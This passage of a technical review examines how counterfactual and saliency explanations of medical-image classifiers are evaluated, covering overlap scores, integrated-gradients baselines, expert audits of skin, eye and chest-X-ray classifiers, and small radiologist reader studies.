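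A bright triangle in a fixed corner is also far easier to find and redraw than a faint scanner artefact. Using several kinds of confounder, as Sun and colleagues did, makes the result more general, but a test with planted confounders can only cover the kinds of shortcut that somebody thought of.

### Overlap with the doctor's outline

Many papers score an explanation by comparing it with the outline of the disease drawn by an expert. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU). If $M$ is the set of pixels that the explanation marks and $L$ is the set inside the outline, then

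$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

In a hypothetical stamped X-ray, the cloudy area covers 3,000 pixels and the triangle covers 100. Classifier A relies on the triangle. An explainer that marks exactly the triangle has an IoU of 0 with the cloudy area. Another marks 2,700 pixels of the cloudy area and 300 pixels around it, so its IoU is 2,700/3,300, or 0.82. Choosing the explainer with the higher IoU would mean rejecting the one that correctly identified the shortcut.

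An explanation scores higher the more it overlaps with the regions the doctor marked. If the classifier relies on those regions too, overlap is a reasonable guide to faithfulness, but the explanation should help to find out whether it does.

Murtaza (2026), in *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There*, evaluated a counterfactual GAN called CX-GAN mainly by overlap. It is a variant of CycleGAN. One generator turns a diseased image into a healthy one. The other produces a change map $G_M(y)$, which, when added to a healthy image $y$, should make it look diseased:

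$$y \;\rightarrow\; y + G_M(y)$$

Murtaza tested it on three sets of images. The synthetic set contains noise images, some with circles at known positions. The tuberculosis set has 326 normal and 336 infected chest X-rays, and the brain set has 463 normal MRI slices and 3,174 with a tumour. The table gives its IoU in per cent, alongside the scores for Grad-CAM and an earlier GAN method, VA-GAN.

| Method | Synthetic | Tuberculosis | Brain tumours |
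|---|---|---|---|
| CX-GAN | 91.4 | 74.7 | 91.4 |
| VA-GAN | 87.2 | 29.2 | 89.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 30.7 | 32.3 | 54.7 |

VA-GAN's reported IoU for tuberculosis is probably too low. Murtaza also reports a Dice score, a related overlap measure, of 53.9 for the same maps, which requires an IoU of at least 36.9. CX-GAN would still score far higher.

These are good results for locating disease without outlines in the training data. But none of CX-GAN's losses includes a classifier's output, so, like a plain CycleGAN, it would treat A and B identically in the test with triangles. Even on the synthetic images, the known answer is the circle's location, not what a classifier used. Murtaza criticises Grad-CAM for covering only a small set of features, but a small marked area may be correct if the classifier uses only part of the tumour.

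In a preliminary study of chest X-rays, *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025) used the same kind of image code as Cohen and colleagues but shifted it without a diagnostic classifier. They fitted a linear boundary between the codes of 250 X-rays labelled with a finding and 250 without it, then moved each patient's code at right angles to that boundary. They compared the resulting maps directly with those from Cohen and colleagues' method, in which the diagnostic classifier determines the direction of the shift.

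For an enlarged heart, the maps made without the classifier had a higher IoU than those made with it, 0.36 against 0.29. If overlap measured faithfulness, the maps made without the classifier would be the more faithful explanation of it. For the other four findings, the maps made with the classifier scored higher. For fluid around the lung, for example, they reached 0.14, against 0.06 for the best version without it. Maksudov and colleagues suspect that their image network could not reproduce small features well enough, and that an enlarged heart is easier because it is always in roughly the same place. They call IoU only a proxy for human evaluation.

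### A planted tumour and a better baseline

In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) took healthy brain MRI slices, implanted a tumour-shaped object in a random half, and trained a classifier to tell the two halves apart. Because the split was random, only the object or traces of its insertion could reliably separate the groups. The original of each altered slice is its exact counterfactual, since it shows what the scan would look like without the object.

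They used this dataset to test a method called integrated gradients. It blends a neutral image, the baseline $b$, into the scan $x$ and adds up how the classifier's output $C$ responds along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial C\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The baseline is often a black image, which causes problems when the disease looks dark. A collapsed lung can leave a dark area on an X-ray. The difference $x_i - b_i$ is close to zero there, so the area gets almost no credit, however strongly the classifier responds to it. Geiger and colleagues replace the black image with a generated healthy version of the patient's scan.

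Their mathematical argument starts from a perfect counterfactual $x^*$, which differs from the scan only in the features that cause the prediction. Under assumptions about how smoothly the classifier responds, the error caused by any other baseline has an upper limit proportional to its distance from $x^*$:

$$\lVert \text{IG}(x; b) - \text{IG}(x; x^*) \rVert_2 \leq K \lVert b - x^* \rVert_2$$

Here $K$ depends on the classifier and the scan. The results of the experiment with planted tumours were consistent with this. The maps matched the planted object best when the baseline was the untouched slice, less well when it was a generated version, and worst when it was a black image.

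They then tested real disease, using chest X-rays with a collapsed lung, brain scans with tumours, and pressure recordings from the oesophagus. They generated healthy versions in two ways. One used a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses and rebuilds images, to search for a version that the classifier labelled healthy. The other used a diffusion model guided only by the label "healthy", without the classifier. The table shows how much of each map lies outside the area experts had marked, so lower is better.

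| Map | Oesophagus | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference map, diffusion model | 91% | 97% | 90% |
| Difference map, VAE | 87% | 97% | 89% |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Integrated gradients, diffusion baseline | 75% | 85% | 60% |
| Integrated gradients, VAE baseline | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The difference maps do worst even though the generators changed the marked areas most. In the brain scans, the diffusion model changed the average pixel inside the outline about 5.4 times as much as the average pixel outside it. But if a tumour covers 2% of the image, about 90% of the total change is still outside the outline. Much of that is the sum of many tiny differences, which a difference map shows whether or not they affect the classifier.

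Integrated gradients can filter out these differences because it multiplies each one by the classifier's response, but it cannot highlight anything the generator failed to change. Suppose a classifier's score for "tumour" is 3, of which the tumour contributes 1 and a scanner artefact 2. The diffusion model removes the tumour and leaves the artefact. Since $x_i - b_i$ is zero at every pixel of the artefact, the map attributes nothing to the artefact. The map lies entirely on the tumour and gets a perfect overlap score, although the classifier relied mostly on the artefact. The only warning is that the classifier's score for the "healthy" image is 2 instead of 0.

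The mathematical argument is also no longer useful here. The healthy slice in the planted dataset lacks the only feature the classifier could use, but a perfectly healthy version of a hospital scan is a perfect counterfactual only if the classifier relies on the disease.

Geiger and colleagues also found signs that their classifiers may not rely entirely on the area the experts outlined. They took the map with the black baseline and deleted everything outside the experts' outline. If the classifier relied on the outlined area, removing the pixels that this map ranked highest should have lowered its confidence quickly, but it did not do so reliably. Either the classifiers used information outside the outlines, or replacing pixels confused them for other reasons, and the experiment could not separate the two. Geiger and colleagues concluded that removing pixels was not a suitable test for finding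 medically meaningful maps, and relied on overlap with the outlines. They nevertheless describe the maps as more faithful, although a higher overlap score could mean a less faithful map if the classifiers did use information outside the outlines.

### Reflecting a scan in the decision boundary

Mirror-CFE, described by Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, tries to make counterfactual images faithful by building them from the classifier's own features. The last layer of an image classifier receives a list of features $z$ and computes a score. With two classes, the score is $w^T z + b$, and the prediction flips where it crosses zero. Mirror-CFE treats this boundary as a mirror and moves the features straight through it:

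$$z_k = z - 2k\,\frac{w^T z + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

(The published formula divides by the length of $w$ only once, which is correct only if that length is 1.) The new score is $1 - 2k$ times the old one. For the nodule with a malignancy output of 0.82, the old score is 1.5. At $k = 0.5$, the new score is 0 and the output is 0.50. At $k = 0.6$, the output is 0.43, and at $k = 1$, the full reflection, it is 0.18.

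A generator then produces an image for each $z_k$. Mirror-CFE calculates what the classifier's output for that image should be, so Chowdhury and colleagues can compare this with the actual output. The average difference was 0.014 for handwritten digits, 0.024 for pictures of clothes and 0.015 for microscope images of two types of blood cell, the only medical images they used.

They call this a measure of faithfulness, but it is closer to the graded response in the table of checks. One of the generator's losses trains it to match the intended output, so good agreement is partly a result of training. Many images could also produce the same output, and a discriminator and several other losses influence which one the generator generates. They report the measure only for their own method because the rival methods do not calculate an intended output.

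To detect invisible noise, Chowdhury and colleagues blurred the altered images slightly and tested whether the predictions stayed flipped. This test cannot rule out adversarial changes in the medical images, because blood-cell images altered by PGD, a standard adversarial attack, also passed it. Taking the first image in each series that flipped, 99% of Mirror-CFE's blood cells had the intended prediction both before and after blurring. PGD's flip rate was also 99% before and after. Chowdhury and colleagues also describe one of their first flipped blood-cell images as adversarial. The test worked better on the digits, where blurring reduced the attack's success from 100% to 74%.

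### Which checks researchers have run

Flip rates are available for GANterfactual, MoPaDi, the graded chest X-rays and Mirror-CFE. Singla and colleagues also tested their X-rays for graded response and realism, and Chowdhury and colleagues measured closeness and realism. The evidence for CX-GAN comes mostly from overlap with outlines.

Published evaluations of the lung-nodule explainer, GANterfactual, the graded chest X-rays, MoPaDi, CX-GAN and Mirror-CFE appear to include neither a scrambled classifier nor a planted shortcut with a clean classifier for comparison. Some tests come closer. Singla and colleagues erased pacemakers from X-rays, and Žigutytė and colleagues separated colour from tissue structure. Both changed one feature and measured the classifier's response. Geiger and colleagues planted an object to compare baselines for integrated gradients, but did not test whether a generator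 would leave the object unchanged when the classifier did not use it.

The computation these tests require may be one reason for the gap. An explainer whose generators learn from the classifier must be retrained for the scrambled classifier and for each of the two classifiers in the triangle test. This takes a lot of computation for large X-rays, but much less for 64 × 64 pixel images of lung nodules.

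## Expert audits of skin, eye and chest classifiers

An auditor examining a real product does not know which feature the classifier uses, unlike researchers running a test with planted triangles. One approach is to have experts look through many altered images, write down what changed in each, and infer from their notes what the classifier responds to in general. They work before or apart from any patient's care, so they have time for checks that a clinician with a single scan could not do. But the result also depends on how well the experts can describe the changes.

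### COVID-19 classifiers and the letters on an X-ray

Many early COVID-19 classifiers learned from positive chest X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. In *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, DeGrave (2024) describes how he, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee rebuilt such classifiers. The classifiers reached an AUC of 0.99 on new X-rays from the same sources, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on X-rays from other hospitals.

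To find out how the sources differed, they trained a CycleGAN to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and back. It made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as expected for COVID-19. It also added and removed the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, and changed the brightness at the image borders, which depends partly on the patient's position. They trained the CycleGAN without a classifier, so these changes showed only what a classifier could have used.

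When they gave the classifiers the translated X-rays, the AUC fell from 0.99 to between 0.11 and 0.14, meaning that the classifiers now usually ranked positive images below negative ones. DeGrave concludes that the CycleGAN had changed roughly everything the classifiers used, and perhaps more. This slightly overstates the result, because a prediction can flip when only some of the relevant features have changed.

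Stronger evidence came from swapping the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray by hand and comparing the effect with swaps of 1,000 random patches of the same size. The classifier's log odds of COVID-19, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, rose from −13.86 to −0.01 for the negative X-ray, which takes the probability $p$ from about one in a million to one half. For the positive X-ray, the log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which still leaves a probability of 0.99. A random sample of 20 X-rays confirmed that markers mattered more than random patches. Cropping out the markers and retraining did not improve the results at other hospitals, probably because the classifiers could rely on other shortcuts instead.

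### Five skin classifiers and a red dot

In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) included the skin-image classifier in the generator's training. Their preprint, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, describes an audit of five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes such as moles.

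DeepDerm reproduces an academic network once praised for performing as well as dermatologists. ModelDerm is also an academic network, and a later version is approved for use in Europe. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) are phone apps, whose networks the team extracted from the installation files. SIIM-ISIC is a smaller version of a competition winner. The developers of some other prominent systems declined to share them. None of the five classifiers did well on images of 282 biopsied lesions from patients with varied skin tones, the only test images that were certainly not used to train them.

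The generator is based on the 2019 "tuning knob" method of Singla and colleagues. Its target is one of ten score ranges, as it was for their graded chest X-rays.

DeGrave and colleagues' most important change was to have the discriminator compare an altered image with real images of any score, instead of real images from the target range. This is much like the mixed pool used for the lung nodules.

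Researchers tested the difference between the original and new discriminators with a planted feature. A classifier first learned to recognise malignant lesions from images without added marks. The researchers then put a red dot in the corner of every melanoma image and used these images to train two generators. The generator with the original discriminator altered the dot, although the classifier had never had a reason to use it. The generator with the new discriminator left the dot unchanged.

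This covers the half of the triangle test in which the classifier ignores the planted feature. The dot was not too hard to draw, since one of the generators altered it. But the team did not train a second classifier to rely on the dot, so we don't know whether the new generator would have changed it if the classifier had used it.

The new discriminator still favours features that usually occur together, so a generator that darkens a lesion may also give it a ragged border that the classifier ignores. DeGrave and colleagues write that every attribute that differs within a pair of altered images matters to the classifier, but their training method only makes this more likely.

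The audit needed ten generators, one for each classifier on each of two image collections. One collection had 20,260 dermoscopic images, taken with an instrument that magnifies the skin, and the other had 889 ordinary clinical photographs. Each generator took between a week and a month to train. The suggested weight for the round-trip loss in the original method was 100. The team lowered it until they could see the changes, settling on 3, so the size of the changes depends partly on what people can see.

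### What two dermatologists wrote down

For each lesion, the generator produced one version that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. The dermatologists compared these versions with each other, not with the original. If a generator slightly blurs every image it produces, both versions are blurred, so the dermatologists won't mistake the blur for something that influenced the classifier.

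The team kept a lesion only if the pairs for all five classifiers fell on the correct sides of the decision threshold and neither dermatologist saw artefacts in them. This left 100 dermoscopic images and 92 photographs, or 960 pairs. The selection made the classifiers easy to compare, but it excluded lesions that at least one generator could not redraw well.

Two board-certified dermatologists who co-wrote the study, each with six years of experience, judged the pairs independently. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the whole set would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours. Neither knew which version was supposed to be malignant or which classifier was involved. They first chose the version that looked more like melanoma, then described the differences in their own words. After each had done 100 pairs, the team grouped their terms into a list for the remaining pairs, though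 the dermatologists could still add new terms.

For each classifier, the score of a feature $a$ in direction $d$ is the average over both dermatologists and all $n$ pairs:

$$S_{a,d} = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{e=1}^{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_{e,a,d,i}$$

Here $s_{e,a,d,i}$ is 1 if dermatologist $e$ noted that difference in pair $i$, and 0 otherwise. The table lists some of the main features.

| Feature | Version in which it was stronger | Accepted sign of melanoma? |
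|---|---|---|
| Dark pigment in the lesion | Malignant for all five, except ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| Irregular pigment network | Malignant for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| Several colours in the lesion | Usually malignant | Yes |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Usually malignant, most prominently for SIIM-ISIC | Yes |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant on photographs | No |
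| Prominent skin grooves | Benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | No |
| Pink surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | No |
| Dark surrounding skin | Malignant on photographs, most often for SIIM-ISIC | No |

The most common difference was darker pigment in the lesion, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs. Darker pigment had the opposite effect on ModelDerm's predictions for dermoscopic images, which were not in its training data.

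Some features that are not accepted signs could still carry medical information. Hair may indicate where on the body a lesion is, and skin grooves may reflect the patient's age. But DeGrave and colleagues consider the dependence on lighting and colour balance almost certainly undesirable. The darker surrounding skin is more worrying, because it could mean that dark skin itself makes the classifier more likely to rate a lesion as suspicious. It appeared most prominently for SIIM-ISIC, which had trained only on images of light skin. The images cannot show whether the classifier depends on skin tone or lighting, because the generator may not have separated the two. Dependence on either could put patients with dark skin at a disadvantage, since camera makers often tune colours for light skin.

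The team had first tried three kinds of saliency map, which showed only that a classifier might be focusing on the lesion, and sometimes not even that. A saliency map is unlikely to distinguish the number of colours in a mole from its darkness, because both are in the same place.

Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which version of an image looked more malignant, although other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma. A classifier can therefore match dermatologists' judgements of what looks malignant without being the most accurate.

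### Turning 20,260 images pink

DeGrave and colleagues checked one finding without a generator by shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images with a formula and rerunning the classifiers. DeepDerm gave pinker images lower malignancy scores and Scanoma gave them higher ones, consistent with the altered pairs. The result also supports the idea that the "pink skin" in the pairs was a tint over the whole image, such as a camera setting can cause.

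The largest average change was a drop of 0.17 for DeepDerm, but the dermatologists had noted pinkness most often in SIIM-ISIC's pairs, at up to 42%. How often a feature changes is therefore a poor guide to how strongly it affects the classifier, because the frequency also depends on how many lesions the feature applies to, how easily the generator can draw it, and whether a dermatologist notices it.

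The team takes this experiment as validation of the features found in the pairs, but the experiment tested only colour. They had no reliable way to add an irregular pigment network to a mole without altering anything else, so the evidence for that feature comes from the generators alone. Retraining a generator for Scanoma produced the same main differences. They were therefore not an accident of one training run, but they could still come from a bias that all generators of this design share.

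### How StylEx isolates an attribute

A pair of skin images often differs in several ways at once. StylEx, a method from Google, is designed to change one attribute at a time. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied it to photographs of the outer eye and retina, and to chest X-rays. They trained classifiers for eight tasks, including some that doctors do not normally perform with such images, such as recognising a smoker from the retina.

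With the classifier $C$ finished and its weights fixed, an encoder $E$ and a generator $G$ learn to rebuild each image. Besides the usual adversarial loss, they minimise

$$0.1\big[\lvert x - G(E(x)) \rvert + \mathrm{LPIPS}(x, G(E(x)))\big] + 0.1\, D_{KL}\big(C(x) \,\|\, C(G(E(x)))\big)$$

The first bracket compares the rebuilt image with the original, pixel by pixel and by LPIPS distance. The last term penalises any change in the classifier's output. Suppose a classifier for anaemia responds to eyeliner. If the generator leaves the eyeliner out, the output changes and the loss rises, so training pushes the generator to draw it. Unlike the skin generators, this one is not trained to flip a prediction.

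The flipping happens afterwards, during a search. The generator used here, a StyleGAN2, controls an image through 5,952 numbers called style coordinates. Lang and colleagues discarded the first 2,048, which tended to cause coarse and unrealistic changes. They moved each of the others up and down by four standard deviations on 1,000 images and counted how often the classifier's output changed by more than 0.15. A coordinate usually passed if this happened in about 10% of the images of both classes, or 20% of one class. It also had to push the output in a consistent direction.

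These thresholds are low. An attribute can pass even if it makes little difference in most images, and a change from 0.82 to 0.66 counts even though the predicted class stays the same. The direction rule could also exclude features that the classifier really uses. For example, if a classifier labels X-rays abnormal when they are too dark or too bright, exposure may fail the test.

The search left 42 attributes across the eight tasks. The panel had time to discuss only 15, which one expert in each field selected for being clear, realistic and not redundant. Realism included whether a change seemed physiologically plausible. That criterion makes sense for finding new signs of disease, but an implausible change may be the shortcut an auditor is looking for.

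### Eyes, retinas and chests before the panel

Two ophthalmologists discussed the eye images, and a radiologist discussed the X-rays. Six others took part in both panels: two machine-learning engineers, two epidemiologists, a human-computer interaction specialist, and a scientist with experience across medical fields. For each attribute, the panel saw five animated images and the changing predictions. Clinicians first described what changed. The social scientists then added their comments while viewing the clinicians' notes, and everyone reviewed all the notes before a joint discussion.

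| Prediction | What raised the classifier's output | The panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes in the lens; a dimmer red reflection from the retina | Known signs |
| Low haemoglobin | Less visible vessels on the white of the eye | Known sign |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Probably a confounder |
| Poor blood sugar control | Paler eyelid margin | Possibly gland disease linked to diabetes |
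| Poor blood sugar control | A thinner pale ring around the cornea | Probably patient selection |
| Smoker | Wider retinal veins | Known association |
| High blood pressure | Narrower retinal arteries | Known sign |
| Male sex | More visible vessels beneath the retina | Unclear, contradicts earlier studies |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Enlarged left heart chamber; wider centre of the chest | Known signs |
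| Abnormal chest X-ray | Darker image | Possibly bedside imaging |
| Black patient | More conspicuous bones | Cause unclear |
| Black patient | Smaller upper lungs; lower collarbones | Probably confounders |

Cataract served as a control, because doctors already know what to look for. The rediscovered signs show that the method can find relevant features. The evidence for the newer suggestions is weaker, because the classifiers for blood sugar control and smoking had AUCs of only 0.70 and 0.71. Lang and colleagues had aimed for roughly 0.8 to be sure that a classifier had learned something relevant.

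### A biological sign or a confounder

In the eyeliner case, the panel reasoned that anaemia does not make people wear eyeliner, so something else had to link the two. The team had also trained the classifier to predict sex and whether a patient was over 60, so they could measure how each attribute affected those outputs. More eyeliner raised the output for female sex as well as for low haemoglobin. Women are more likely to be anaemic and to wear eye makeup, so the panel concluded that makeup was probably a confounder. The social scientists added that the association might differ for darker skin or other colours of eyeliner.

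The pale ring around the cornea was harder to explain. At first, the medical experts did not know whether it raised or lowered the output. They noted that the ring becomes more common with age and that blood sugar control tends to worsen with age, which suggested that a thicker ring would raise the output, but it lowered the output instead. Researchers who knew the dataset then pointed out that it came from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease, which referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were relatively healthy. Plots of blood sugar and eye disease against age supported this explanation.

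Without that reversal, the panel might have accepted the first explanation, which was medically sound but wrong for this dataset. Experts can often find a plausible reason for an effect in either direction. For example, the study's results section links darker, overexposed X-rays to the "abnormal" prediction, while its abstract refers to underexposure. The proposed reason, that bedside X-rays vary more in exposure and show sicker patients, could explain either version, so it doesn't help decide which is right.

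The panel was especially careful about race. Some studies report different average bone densities between racial groups, which could explain the conspicuous bones, but nutrition, environment and other unmeasured factors could cause such differences, so the panel declined to call the attribute biological. For the collarbones, it looked at how the X-rays were taken. Collarbones appear higher on bedside X-rays, and Black patients are more often admitted to hospital, so the panel expected higher collarbones to raise the output for Black patients, but the classifier did the opposite. This could be because 76% of the X-rays of White patients in this dataset were taken in the front-to-back view typical of bedside imaging, compared with 69% of those of Black patients, though Lang and colleagues say this needs further investigation.

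### Radiologists with a checklist

*CheXplaining in Style* (Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues, 2022) applied a StylEx-type generator to chest X-rays. Searching along eight combined directions instead of thousands of single coordinates cut the search from 12 hours to 5 minutes and still flipped 91% to 95% of the predictions. Radiologists first listed the signs of an enlarged heart, fluid around the lung and collapsed lung tissue. They then checked which signs appeared when the generator moved ten healthy X-rays along each of three directions per disease, and found most of the main ones. Writing the checklist in advance protects against explanations invented afterwards, but it directs attention to medically expected changes, which seldom include shortcuts. The generator's discriminator also received the classifier's predicted label, so it could reward typical signs of disease that the classifier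 ignored, as in the red-dot test. In one example, a pacemaker appeared in an X-ray altered to show an enlarged heart. Atad and colleagues infer that the classifier associates pacemakers with heart disease, but training against the discriminator could have added the pacemaker even if the classifier ignored it.

### From a visible change to a tested claim

Experts in an audit describe images in words, and two experts may choose different words or see different things. For the skin images, a score of 0.5 could mean that both dermatologists saw a feature in the same half of the pairs, or that one saw it in every pair and the other in none. DeGrave and colleagues report how well each dermatologist agreed with the classifiers about which version looked malignant, but not how well the two agreed with each other about the features. The StylEx panel members read one another's notes and discussed them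 before reaching conclusions, so their agreement cannot count as several independent opinions. Lang and colleagues also found attributes that experts could see changing but could not describe.

Even a clear description may leave something out, because changing one style coordinate in the generator can alter the picture in several places or add a faint pattern that nobody sees. When thicker eyeliner appears and the classifier's output rises, the classifier may be responding to a slight darkening of the eyelid rather than to the eyeliner. In the skin pairs, where many features can change together, hybrid images like those that separated colour from tissue structure in the tumour slides could show how much each feature contributes.

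The eyeliner finding contains two claims that need separate tests. Researchers could test whether the classifier responds to eyeliner by photographing the same people with and without it and comparing the outputs. They could test whether sex explains the association with anaemia by checking whether, among women, those who wear eyeliner still have lower haemoglobin. Lang and colleagues propose a similar comparison within each sex, and for the X-rays they suggest examining the two views separately. They present the panel's conclusions as hypotheses and warn that the current method may not reliably explain an individual prediction in the clinic.

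## Whether explanations help clinicians catch a wrong prediction

Dermatologists who audit a classifier can compare hundreds of altered images. A radiologist at work has one scan and one prediction, and she has to decide whether to accept it. An explanation helps her if it raises her confidence when the classifier is right and lowers it when the classifier is wrong. With $\Delta_{right}$ and $\Delta_{wrong}$ as the average changes in confidence, the benefit is

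$$B = \Delta_{right} - \Delta_{wrong}$$

An explanation that raises a radiologist's confidence by half a point for every prediction, right or wrong, has a benefit of zero. It would score well in a survey about trust, but the radiologist would be no better at telling which predictions were wrong.

Most of the evidence is about trust. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 evaluations of decision-support systems, typically with fewer than 25 clinicians. Explanations generally raised clinicians' trust and diagnostic confidence, and often increased their mental effort. The residents who saw the graded chest X-rays rated only their own understanding, and nearly all the people who tested GANterfactual were laypeople.

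### How Latent Shift turns an X-ray into a video

In *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021) asked radiologists about right and wrong predictions separately. Their explainer, Latent Shift, changes the compressed code of an X-ray, much as MoPaDi does for tissue slides, but with a plain autoencoder instead of a diffusion model. The encoder $E$ compresses the X-ray $x$ from 50,176 pixels to a code $z$ of 4,608 numbers, and the decoder $D$ turns the code back into an image. Both learn without labels or the classifier, so a hospital could train them once and use them with any classifier whose gradients it can access.

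With $f$ as the classifier's output, the shifted code and the new image are

$$z_\lambda = z + \lambda\, \frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z}, \qquad x_\lambda = D(z_\lambda)$$

Each value of $\lambda$ gives one frame of a short looping video. Negative values lower the classifier's output. A small step changes the output by about $\lambda \lVert g \rVert^2$, where $g$ is the gradient in the formula. If $\lVert g \rVert^2$ were 0.001, a $\lambda$ of −300 would lower an output of 0.82 to roughly 0.52. This estimate is less reliable for larger steps, so a search program lowers $\lambda$ by 10 at a time and runs the classifier again after each step.

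Cohen and colleagues write that they let the prediction fall by 30% and rise by 5%, because the videos were clearest when they showed the disease being removed. But their published search procedure continues until the output has fallen by more than 0.5. An X-ray that scores 0.82 would still be positive after a fall of 0.30 but negative after a fall of 0.5, so it is unclear how many videos ended in a true counterfactual image.

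The length of the code affects how well the decoder prevents invisible noise and draws meaningful changes instead. With a long code, the changes were spotty and did not clearly alter the disease. A shorter code let the heart grow and shrink smoothly, but if the code was too short, the ribs disappeared. Cohen and colleagues chose the length partly by looking at the results, so the videos reflect what they considered a good explanation.

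The method has no discriminator to reward typical signs of disease or health, which removes one reason for a generator to add features the classifier does not use. But the autoencoder loses information. Rebuilding an X-ray without any shift lowered the classifier's output by 0.12 on average when the X-ray showed the finding and by 0.04 when it did not. For an enlarged heart, the average output fell from 0.53 to 0.40 with the classifier later used in the reader study. The rebuilt X-ray had lost something the classifier relied on, and the video cannot show what was lost because it starts from that rebuilt image.

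Cohen and colleagues tested Latent Shift by randomising a classifier's weights layer by layer and comparing the resulting maps with the originals. Latent Shift's maps stopped resembling the originals fastest, so its explanations depend on the classifier. Maps from guided backpropagation stayed similar even after much of the network had been randomised.

### Two radiologists and 240 predictions

Two radiologists, with two and twelve years of experience, judged 240 chest X-rays from a public collection. The classifier had predicted one of six findings in each: atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), an enlarged heart, fluid around the lung, lung opacity, a mass, or pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). Each finding had 40 X-rays, and half of the predictions were false positives.

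The radiologists saw every X-ray twice, once with three saliency maps side by side and once with the video and a heat map of the changes. Each time, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in the prediction and whether the classifier was using the correct feature.

*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) reports the same study's results for individual findings. The table shows how much higher confidence was with the video than with the saliency maps. The last row and column are derived from the published averages.

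| Finding | Correct predictions | False predictions | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | +0.15 | +0.04 | 0.11 |
| Mass | +0.25 | −0.15 | 0.40 |
| Atelectasis | +0.23 | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Average of the other four | about +0.1 | about +0.1 | about 0 |

The rise for correct predictions was significant ($p = 0.01$) and the rise for false ones was not ($p = 0.57$). This does not establish that the two rises differ, and the difference is what matters for catching errors. Each average covers 240 ratings, with standard deviations of 0.95 and 1.06. Treating the ratings as independent gives a 95% interval for the benefit of

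$$0.11 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.95^2 + 1.06^2}{240}} \approx -0.07 \text{ to } 0.29$$

The video may have helped a little or not at all. Cohen and colleagues had expected lower confidence in the false predictions, and they see a risk of overconfidence. They add that some labels may have been wrong, which could have justified higher confidence in some predictions counted as false.

For masses, confidence moved in the desired direction both times. One reason may be that the classifier sometimes classified a port as a mass. A port is a small device under the skin of the chest through which patients receive drugs. In the video the port shrank, so a radiologist could see that the classifier had not found a mass. A heat map would have marked the same spot, but a radiologist might have thought that the classifier was responding to something in the lung behind the port.

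The result for masses comes from 40 ratings of correct predictions and 40 of false ones. If these varied as much as the ratings overall, the interval for the benefit would run from about −0.04 to 0.84. Masses and atelectasis also stand out only because they had the best results of the six. The port is a convincing example of how a video can expose an error, but nobody has counted how often this happens.

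Pneumothorax was difficult with either display. One radiologist was sure that the classifier sometimes predicted it only because a chest tube, which doctors insert to drain the air, was visible. Maps from every method also overlapped very little with the area that experts had marked. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the X-rays, at 224 × 224 pixels, were too coarse to show the thin edge of the lung. They did not erase the tubes and rerun the classifier, so the radiologist's explanation remains unconfirmed.

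The question about confidence is also ambiguous when a prediction relies on a chest tube. A patient with a tube may well have a pneumothorax, so the prediction can be right for a bad reason. A radiologist who notices this might give a low rating because the reasoning is poor or a high one because the answer is correct. The radiologist did not count a pneumothorax that had already resolved, although the label might have included it.

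### What two readers can establish

More X-rays would reduce the uncertainty about these two radiologists, but generalising to other radiologists requires many readers, because people differ in how readily they trust software. Ud Din and colleagues rate every study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias. The more experienced reader also has the same initials as a co-author of the paper, who may have known what the method was supposed to achieve.

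The radiologists never saw a prediction without an explanation, so the study could not show whether the video and the saliency maps both made them more confident in false predictions. The radiologists also did not give their own diagnoses before and after seeing the explanations, so the study measured their confidence in the classifier, not their diagnostic accuracy.

Both radiologists nevertheless preferred the video. One found it more intuitive and said that, except for pneumothorax, it usually increased their confidence that the classifier was looking at what a radiologist would look at. This comment is about plausibility. The same radiologist noticed that the classifier missed some large masses even when its prediction was correct, and that it often seemed to respond to the border of an abnormality or to the opposite lung.

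### Larger experiments with other explanations

The larger trials used heat maps, boxes or example images, so their results may not carry over to altered scans. Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial led by Sarah Jabbour and published in JAMA in 2023. It involved 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read short case descriptions with chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing failure. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one, and about half of the clinicians also saw explanations.

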